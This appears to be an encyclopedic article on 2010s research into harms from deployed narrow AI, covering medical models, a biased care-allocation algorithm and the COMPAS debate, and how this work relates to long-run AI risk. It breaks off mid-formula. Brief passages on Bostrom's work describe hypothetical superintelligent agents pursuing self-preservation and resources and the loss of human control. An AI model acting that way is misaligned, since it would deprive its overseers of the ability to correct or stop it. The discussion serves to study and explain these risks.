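# Early ethics research on deployed narrow AI in the 2010s and its relation to long-run risk

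## Narrow AI and two kinds of concern about it before 2015

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as finding faces in photographs, reading retinal images for signs of disease or estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. In the 2010s companies, hospitals and public offices put many such systems to use, and a growing body of research examined the harm they did or could do. Writers on AI ethics usually call this near-term concern because it deals with AI that exists or will soon be in use. A smaller group in the same years worried about severe or lasting harm from AI much more capable than any that then existed. This long-run concern included existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

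In the decade before 2015, the same panels and sometimes the same texts dealt with both the harms of existing AI systems and the long-run risks of superintelligent machines. From about 2015, some researchers treated the two concerns as rivals, charging that talk of superintelligent machines drew attention away from harms already happening. The opposite complaint, that work on present systems used up people and money that long-run safety research needed, was rarer.

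### Narrow systems and their spread after 2012

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. It differs from narrow AI in its breadth. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers. The paper was written by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the goals of future AI. They compared narrow programs to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, whereas only a human can watch both and learn to do either. A review of Bostrom's later work, Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, similarly contrasted narrow programs with an ordinary person, who plays several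 games, serves on a jury and plans for retirement. The reviewer added that nobody has a firm account of what "intelligence" means, which makes any forecast of AGI unreliable.

Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" for intellects that far outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that the definition needs the word "many" because computers have long beaten people in single domains, from arithmetic to chess.

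Until about 2012, narrow systems were poor at perceiving their surroundings. Methods for planning, search and decision-making assumed that someone would supply the program with a description of them. Bart Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from around 2014, recalled that the self-driving car Stanley had driven around "blind" in 2005. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, overcame much of this weakness. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and similar methods soon improved speech recognition. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s. According to Selman, they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, and many researchers had given up on them in the meantime. He also noted commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new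 to the field.

Deep learning reached phones first, in speech recognition and the automatic sorting of photographs. Medical imaging followed, because a network could learn to grade scans from thousands that doctors had already labelled. Police forces adopted face recognition, which also depended on deep learning, but the risk scores used in criminal courts mostly came from older and simpler statistical models. "Narrow AI" in the debates of the 2010s therefore covers techniques of very different ages, and some of the best-known harms did not depend on the advances of 2012.

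### Shared ground in the 2000s

Scholars had begun to work on the ethics of such systems well before then. One strand was machine ethics, which *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson) defined as developing ethics for machines rather than for the people who use them. Computer scientists and philosophers met at a symposium on the subject in 2005, and *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) summarised the work presented there.

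The Andersons' own program, for example, dealt with only one medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The researchers scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and promote the patient's welfare. They then gave a learning program cases on which they believed ethicists agreed, and it extracted a rule for choosing when the duties conflicted.

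Researchers in machine ethics were motivated by machines already in use. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, began with driverless trains, which might one day have to choose between hitting five workers and hitting a child. They also described a credit card company's computer that blocked Colin Allen's card after he had driven from Texas nearly to the Pacific, and asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation. They denied being futurists and dismissed the idea that robots would enslave or exterminate humanity. But they also raised a difficulty that applies to AI of any strength. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex system, no single person understands all of it, and its designers often cannot predict what it will do in a new situation.

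Machine ethics was closer to the work on long-run risk than to the criticism of deployed narrow AI. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher James Moor distinguished machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences from machines with built-in ethical reactions, machines that apply general ethical principles, and full ethical agents, which make judgements across many situations and can often justify them. Machine ethics aimed at machines that apply principles. The risk scores and face recognition systems of the 2010s had ethical consequences but did no ethical reasoning, so their critics mostly counted errors rather than working on moral philosophy for machines. Among writers on long-run risk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommended Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* and thought that engineers of AGI would have to treat ethical reasoning itself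 as something to build.

The Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures also considered both concerns. Eric Horvitz commissioned it in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became well-known sceptics about the danger of superhuman AI. The members split into three groups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term challenges, and ethical and legal questions, and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

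Horvitz and Selman (2009) published the panel's interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Members were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group complained that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the opportunities and difficulties of real applications. It suggested telling people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The shorter-term group listed issues including privacy, learning systems that can explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between machine and human control, and malware that uses AI to study its victims.

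The panel still saw some value in long-run questions. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was. More members supported research into understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, to reduce surprises. That research is useful both for narrow systems, such as one that controls a train, and for a candidate AGI.

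In 2014 Stanford University accepted Horvitz's proposal for a century-long programme with a new study every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed privacy, liability, employment and autonomous weapons alongside the loss of control of intelligent machines. Horvitz argued for studying loss of control even if the fears proved baseless, since research could either calm people or guide precautions. He was not mainly a critic of AI, and he thought that delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals and transport led to deaths, which would probably continue to outweigh the harms that worried others. He also asked whether premature anxiety about losing control might slow valuable research.

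Selman, who had chaired the panel with Horvitz, reported that in 2009 AI researchers generally felt that the risk warnings came from outside the field and were too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change in "a good fraction" of researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. This is one participant's impression, not a survey finding. If he was right, the success of narrow systems made long-run concern more respectable among the people who built them. He proposed building safeguards into AI systems, including provable limits on their behaviour. Verification was also among the research topics that accompanied the 2015 open letter on AI research.

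### A mortgage algorithm and a superintelligence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter, written for a Cambridge handbook of artificial intelligence, was circulating by the summer of 2011, when a blogger, Pendleton (2011), wrote about it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter opens with the example of a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. But statistics show that the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. When ten applicants whom human judges rate as equally qualified apply, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

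Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested that the algorithm might be using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else. For example, it might rely on the addresses of people who were born in or once lived in poor areas, which would let it recover the information the bank had removed. An auditor could discover this in a decision tree or a Bayesian network, whose steps a programmer can inspect, but it might be almost impossible to discover in a complicated neural network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the example to argue that any algorithm that takes over a social function should meet certain criteria, including transparency, predictability, resistance to manipulation and clarity about who is responsible. They remarked that machine learning journals seldom discussed such criteria. The case was invented, though they thought something like it might already be happening, and it anticipated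 much of the fairness research of the following years.

The chapter then turns to AGI, starting with the example of Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers could not store a good move for every position, and a machine limited to moves they could think of would never have beaten Kasparov. They gave up predicting individual moves and relied on a less direct property, that the moves would tend to lead to a win. For a general system, which acts in settings that nobody has foreseen, the corresponding property is that the consequences of its actions do not harm people. A designer can specify this property only if the system itself works out the consequences of its actions. Testers cannot watch the system in every situation, so verifying its safety requires examining what it is trying to do.

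After two sections on whether machines could have moral status, the authors turn to superintelligence and compare the stakes. An unjust mortgage refusal harms an individual, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals could extinguish humanity. They give the second concern more weight, and write in their conclusion that current AI raises few ethical issues not already present in the design of cars or power plants. Still, the chapter is evidence that the same authors could hold both concerns and reason from one to the other.

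The paper's near-term and long-term concerns are also linked in practice. For the bank, Bostrom and Yudkowsky preferred methods open to inspection over neural networks and programs produced by simulated evolution. For a future system able to rewrite itself, they guessed that methods based on probability theory would keep its goals more predictable than evolutionary ones would. Both preferences favour methods whose workings people can follow, though for different reasons. After 2012 the field moved towards large neural networks, which made the bank's problem harder and, by their reasoning, probably also made it harder to keep a self-rewriting system's goals predictable.

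Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt only with long-run risk. In a favourable review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage singled out two of the book's theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Together, the theses suggest that a superintelligence would be dangerous, even without malice, unless its designers chose its goals with great care.

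How much time they would have depends on the speed of improvement, which Bostrom wrote as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain increases optimisation power, and growth can become very fast if recalcitrance does not rise as quickly. Brundage collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with no single place where one project could improve them all. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, found little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds up its progress, which casts doubt on the link between effort and results. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that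 growing complexity might stall AI progress. None of these objections showed that a fast takeoff was impossible. Bostrom argued that work on the control problem should start early because solving it might take a long time, and he had not claimed that superintelligence was close.

Brundage thought the book was also somewhat useful for less capable systems, because it explains how designers go wrong when they give a machine goals. He added that AI already affected billions of lives, so governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence was ever built.

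### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" make this history harder to follow. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected definitions of the two terms and found that they mixed four dimensions. Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. The table shows the four dimensions and where the mortgage algorithm falls on each.

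| Dimension | The range of choice for a researcher | The mortgage algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | From current AI to much more advanced AI | Current: ordinary machine learning on loan applications |
| Impacts | From immediate effects to effects far in the future | A refusal is immediate, but a family that cannot buy a house may pass on less wealth for generations |
| Certainty | From well-understood problems to speculative ones | An auditor can count refusals; the effect on inherited wealth is much harder to establish |
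| Extremity | From impacts of every scale to very large ones only | Modest for one applicant, serious if most lenders rely on similar models, and far short of extinction |

The algorithm is near-term in its capabilities but covers a range on the other three dimensions. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought a two-way split would hide cases like this, in which present systems cause injustices that might last very long or prove irreversible. They put much of their own research in this category.

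Prunkl and Whittlestone treated capabilities and impacts as two meanings of "term" in "near-term" and "long-term", and certainty and extremity as reasons for choosing a topic. These two reasons conflict because the largest possible harms tend to be the most speculative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this conflict explained much of the split between what Seth Baum had called presentists and futurists. Moral views also affect the choice. Someone who believes that the worst-off people come first may work on discrimination by present systems whatever they think of the odds of AGI, and would not necessarily have done long-run research otherwise.

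### What crowding out requires

Crowding out, a term from economics, happens when one concern grows by taking people, money or attention that another would otherwise have had. A concern complements another when its growth gives the other more resources, including methods. Two fields can crowd each other out in some ways and complement each other in others, for example if they compete for a funder's budget but share a technique for testing models.

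A claim that one concern crowds out the other has to meet two conditions. The first is that both concerns draw on the same scarce resource, such as the time of a machine learning doctoral student who could take up either subject, a foundation's fixed budget for AI, or an hour of a legislative hearing. The time a civil rights lawyer spends challenging a risk score in court usually doesn't qualify, because few groups researching long-run risk would have hired that lawyer. The pool of resources may also grow, since reports of a biased system may bring in donors who had never given money to AI research.

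Second, there must be evidence that the resource moved from one concern to the other, or would otherwise have gone there. Totals alone are not enough, because both fields can grow while one still gets less than it would have had, and a field can stall for unrelated reasons. Better evidence would be a funder that closed one programme to pay for another, or researchers who explain what they would have worked on instead.

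The claim that long-run worry displaces near-term work is separate from the claim that near-term work displaced long-run research, and evidence for the first does not support the second. Headlines about killer robots, for example, might reduce press coverage of biased software without leading any fairness researcher to give up a project. The AAAI panel touched on both directions in 2009. Its complaint that futurists' scenarios led people to overlook practical problems is an early form of the first claim, applied to public attention, but the interim report included no measurement of that attention. The panel's remedy was to turn attention back to shorter-term challenges, which would have taken attention from long-run questions if it had worked. Selman's recollection suggests that among AI researchers it did not work, or not for long. The rise in long-run concern that he described doesn't show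 that near-term concern encouraged it either, because he attributed the rise to progress in narrow AI rather than to concern about narrow AI's harms.

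## Medical diagnosis: the pneumonia model and the systems that followed

Medicine is a good place to start looking for such evidence because the people who built medical models reported several of the models' best-known failures themselves. One dates from the 1990s but became widely known only after *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described it and proposed a remedy.

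### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions tested machine learning models that estimated a pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The project's funder, Cost-Effective HealthCare, wanted to know whether this could reduce admissions without worsening outcomes. Home treatment can also be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

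Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors.

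Another method in the comparison produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions might have sent asthmatics home, where their risk would have been much higher.

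Developers normally check a model on held-out data, meaning past cases that they set aside during training. That check could not have revealed this error. The held-out asthmatics had also gone to intensive care and had also survived unusually often, so a model with the asthma rule would have scored better on them than a model without it. The records allowed a model to estimate

P(death | patient's features, usual care)

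but the admission decision depended on

P(death | patient's features, treatment at home).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of asthmatics die after intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% fits the past records but badly understates the risk of sending an asthmatic home. More records of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise. Researchers could not simply collect the missing cases, because that would have meant withholding care from asthmatics to see how many died.

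The project's members assumed that the neural networks had picked up the asthma pattern too, although nobody could read it in their weights. They knew of possible repairs, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but stored it in a single weight that a person could change.

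That decision had a drawback, because a model that ranks patients less accurately sends home some people who need a hospital bed and admits others who do not. Nobody tried the networks on patients, so it is unknown whether their hidden errors would have done more harm than the loss of accuracy.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted to avoid this choice between accuracy and safety. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

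g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 otherwise), so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability into log odds, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two features together, such as age and cancer. Without the last sum, the formula is an ordinary generalized additive model (GAM). If every curve is also a straight line, it becomes logistic regression.

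Because the terms are added together, a doctor can look at each one separately, as a line graph for a single feature or a heat map for a pair. The training procedure fits the single-feature curves first. It then ranks all pairs by how much each reduces the remaining error, and adds the best few.

The dataset came from the 1990s project and covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. It had 46 features for each patient, from age and blood pressure to laboratory results and findings on a chest X-ray. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The finished model had 56 terms, one for each feature and 10 for pairs of features, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. They also tested the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

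| Method | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many models and are hard to read, yet GA2M did as well or better. However, the comparison did not include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues mention that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, slightly more than GA2M's lead over it of 0.014. The figures therefore support the claim that a readable model loses little accuracy on records of this kind, but do not show that it loses none.

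The new model learned the asthma pattern again, but this time the pattern was visible in a graph, where having asthma lowered the risk score. A doctor can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Each graph's contribution averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves their average score unchanged. The scores are in log odds, so a total score s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and one extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

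The other graphs showed two more suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The project's researchers had not noticed either pattern in the 1990s, which supports their fear that the networks might have contained other errors. The heart-rate graph was odd because the dataset had no recorded rates between 40 and 120 and gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients. A zero meant that nobody had measured the patient's heart rate or that staff had assumed it was normal.

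This method still depends on a person who can recognise a mistake. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, but they could miss a false pattern that sounds plausible. The graphs show correlations, and they would change if someone retrained the model with a feature added or removed. The data also can't show how high the corrected asthma score should be, because they contain too few asthmatics who stayed at home. The readmission model, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, was too large for anyone to check term by term, so Caruana and colleagues showed the terms that mattered most for individual patients.

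The stated motives were patient safety and clinical acceptance. The paper attributes the choice made in the 1990s to the medical principle "do no harm" and presents GA2M as a way to bring accurate models into hospitals that would otherwise reject them. Caruana (2017) put the point more strongly in a lecture. He described an imaginary model that was trained on a million patients and reached an AUC of 0.95 on test data, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

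### Retinal photographs and the Thai clinics

Additive models suit tables of named measurements but are of little use for photographs, because a single pixel has no medical meaning that a doctor could check on a graph. Developers of image models instead relied on comparing them with specialists.

The most influential early comparison concerned diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes without timely treatment. Google announced its system in the post *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*. The company said it did the work because there was a shortage of specialists, and it hoped to help underserved patients in particular.

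Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained the system on 128,175 photographs from the United States and India. A panel of 54 American ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The network estimated the severity of disease in a photograph, and the training program compared the estimate with the known grade and slightly adjusted the network's 22 million parameters to reduce the error. Google received the photographs without patients' identities, unlike the records in the later dispute over the Royal Free hospital trust's agreement with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

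The researchers tested the system on 9,963 new photographs from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals. For both sets, they took the majority view of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer. The AUC was 0.991 on the American set and 0.990 on the French one, even though no training images came from France.

A screening programme needs high sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that the system flags, and reasonable specificity, the share of the remaining eyes that it clears. When set for high sensitivity, the system reached 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity on the American photographs, and 96.1% and 93.9% on the French ones. The American set had 8,788 photographs of adequate quality, 683 of which showed disease serious enough for a referral. The system would have caught about 666 of these, missed about 17 and raised about 535 false alarms. These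 figures exclude the roughly 12% of American photographs that were too poor for the ophthalmologists to grade. Gulshan and colleagues wrote that further research was needed to determine whether using the system in clinics was feasible and whether it improved care.

Thailand was an obvious place to find out, because it had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) first compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. The test again covered only photographs good enough to grade.

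Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used such a system with patients, observing and interviewing nurses in eleven clinics. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in the Thai provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with the country's health ministry. In the existing routine, a nurse assessed each photograph before an ophthalmologist reviewed it, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses differed in how well they could assess the photographs. The study also described social and environmental conditions in the clinics that affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work, and that a test on stored photographs cannot measure.

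*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded from the study that the technology was not yet working well in production. That conclusion looks too broad given the results of a larger trial. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system's accuracy in detecting vision-threatening disease was 94.7%. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the trial does not show what would happen without them. It does suggest that the difficulties in the eleven clinics came at least partly from the setting rather than from an inability to recognise the disease.

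### Recognising the hospital in a chest X-ray

Chest X-ray models had a problem that was harder to see from inside a single hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They warned that doctors might trust a system more than it deserved and harm patients as a result.

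A network trained on NIH images scored an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. A network trained on Mount Sinai images dropped from 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images. Neither network did significantly worse on images from Indiana, but that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a modest decline.

A network trained on both the NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on a mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of that set and 0.733 on the NIH part. This means it ranked patients better across the two hospitals than within either of them. In Indiana it scored 0.815.

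The explanation is that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays carried the diagnosis, than at NIH, where only 1.2% did. In roughly seven out of ten random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient from the mixed set, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A program can rank such a pair correctly if it can tell the hospitals apart, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues checked this with a trivial model that ignored the images and used only each hospital's rate of pneumonia, and it scored 0.861.

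A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a small metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. The researchers found out only afterwards that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored in inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for a single hospital could have used an image's source to predict the disease.

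Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients each to test whether such differences caused the poor results elsewhere. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the distribution of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate in the training group | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
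| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Both 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the worst score at its own hospitals did best in Indiana. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the researchers changed one factor and held the overall rate constant. It shows that the fault can cause a high internal score.

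In the natural data, software had extracted the Mount Sinai diagnoses from radiologists' reports and counted a case as positive when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used. Part of the difference between hospitals may therefore reflect labeling rather than illness, though the networks could exploit it either way.

Covid-19 datasets allowed similar shortcuts. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model for chest scans whose accuracy dropped from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. Public datasets often took infected and healthy patients from separate sources, so a model could tell the two groups apart by where the scans came from. Zech and colleagues recommended testing models at varied outside hospitals and then in real use, which is a stricter standard than a high score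 on held-out images.

### Cost as a proxy for need

The fourth study examined a system that was already in wide use and predicted its target accurately. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software ranks patients by risk. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such product's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical and insurance records. Stoyanovich and Wood included the article in a university course reader on responsible data science, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

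Outside audits of commercial software can usually document unequal results but not explain them. These researchers, however, had the software's inputs, its predictions and the quantity it was built to predict. Their sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

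At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

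The software did not use race. It predicted a patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues expressed the test for bias as

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

where R is the risk score and Y the outcome of interest. The equation roughly holds if Y is cost and fails if Y is health. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Possible reasons include difficulty in reaching care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A perfect prediction of costs would have kept the bias.

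The main fault in the care algorithm was in what it was trained to predict, so a search for suspicious inputs would have missed it. In the mortgage case that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined, by contrast, the inputs contained stand-ins for race.

The researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Of the patients in the highest-risk group, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying the patients with the highest costs. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3%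 in a simulation that picked patients at random within each level of risk.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The figure comes from a test on records, and the paper does not report what happened to patients afterwards.

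The article's main stated motive was equity, but it also presented health care as a good place to study how algorithmic bias arises. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote it, drew an optimistic lesson in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (The New York Times, 2019), which compared the study with an earlier experiment in which applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks from employers. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus were more cautious. In a commentary, they argued that developers need to model what causes differences between groups, and that some problems call for changing an institution rather than its algorithm.

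### What carries over to long-run research

Researchers concerned about much more capable systems also worry about wrong objectives and failure under new conditions. These are partly the same technical problems as in medicine.

The care algorithm had the wrong objective. Its developers wanted to find people in need, but they had the software predict a measurable substitute for need, which it did well. Predicting that substitute more accurately would not have helped. Bostrom's worry about a superintelligence with badly chosen goals rests on the same reasoning. In both cases, designers have to examine the objective itself, because a system can perform well on a bad objective.

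The X-ray and pneumonia studies illustrate the second worry, which AI safety researchers call distributional shift, where a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Zech and colleagues showed that a network can rely on a feature that works at two hospitals and fails at a third. In the pneumonia case, using the model would have changed the conditions by moving asthmatics out of intensive care. A test on past data could not cover that change, and the same problem applies to any system whose decisions alter the conditions it was trained on.

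The comparison with long-run risk does not extend to the behaviour that researchers in that field fear most. The care algorithm only ranked patients. It could not raise its score by making patients more expensive, and it had no means of resisting a change of target. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns agents that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, so results about a risk score neither confirm nor refute it.

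The opportunities for correction also differ. Zech and colleagues could get images from another hospital, and Obermeyer and colleagues could compare predictions with recorded illness and then train a new model. These repairs depend on having an independent measure of what people want and time to try again. Long-run researchers fear a situation in which the first serious failure cannot be reversed or people can no longer judge the system's results.

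Readable models are also only partly applicable to long-run risk. The pneumonia model is a practical example of the inspectable methods that Bostrom and Yudkowsky preferred in their bank example, but its 56 terms had familiar medical names, while the retinal network's 22 million parameters had none. A system that plans across many domains would presumably be even harder to read. The medical cases give long-run researchers a good reason to inspect a model before trusting it, and a method of doing so that works for small tables of data.

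### People and money

The resources for these studies came mostly from medicine and from companies considering medical products. Caruana's co-authors worked at Microsoft, LinkedIn, a New York hospital and Columbia University. Google employed most of the retinopathy researchers and paid the graders. The National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation funded the study of the care algorithm, and the researchers later worked with the algorithm's manufacturer without pay.

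Little of this money would have been available for research on superintelligence, and the physicians involved were unlikely to have joined that research. It is more plausible that the medical work drew machine learning researchers at Google and Microsoft away from long-run safety, since their skills suited both fields, but those skills are not evidence that they would otherwise have worked on it.

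Caruana and colleagues thank Eric Horvitz for help with the readmission data and model. Horvitz had also commissioned the AAAI panel, so he supported work on both deployed systems and long-run risk. Someone with his position and resources could support both, but a doctoral student with one thesis to write had fewer options.

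## Criminal risk scores: the COMPAS investigation

A criminal risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and American judges consult such scores when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that called the score biased against Black people. The argument that followed drew much more attention to algorithmic fairness, the study of whether a system's errors and benefits fall unequally on different groups. Computer scientists and statisticians produced the central results on risk scores, so this research drew on people whom long-run safety research might also have wanted.

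### Fairness research before 2016

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave one of the field's first formal definitions of fairness. It started from a Wall Street Journal report about a tracking network that guessed website visitors' income and shopping habits. Capital One used the guesses to choose which credit cards to show each visitor, which might have steered members of minorities towards worse offers. Julia Angwin, who later led the COMPAS investigation, co-wrote the report.

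Their principle was that a system should treat similar people similarly. Suppose d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 to 1, and M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person x each possible outcome. The rule is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

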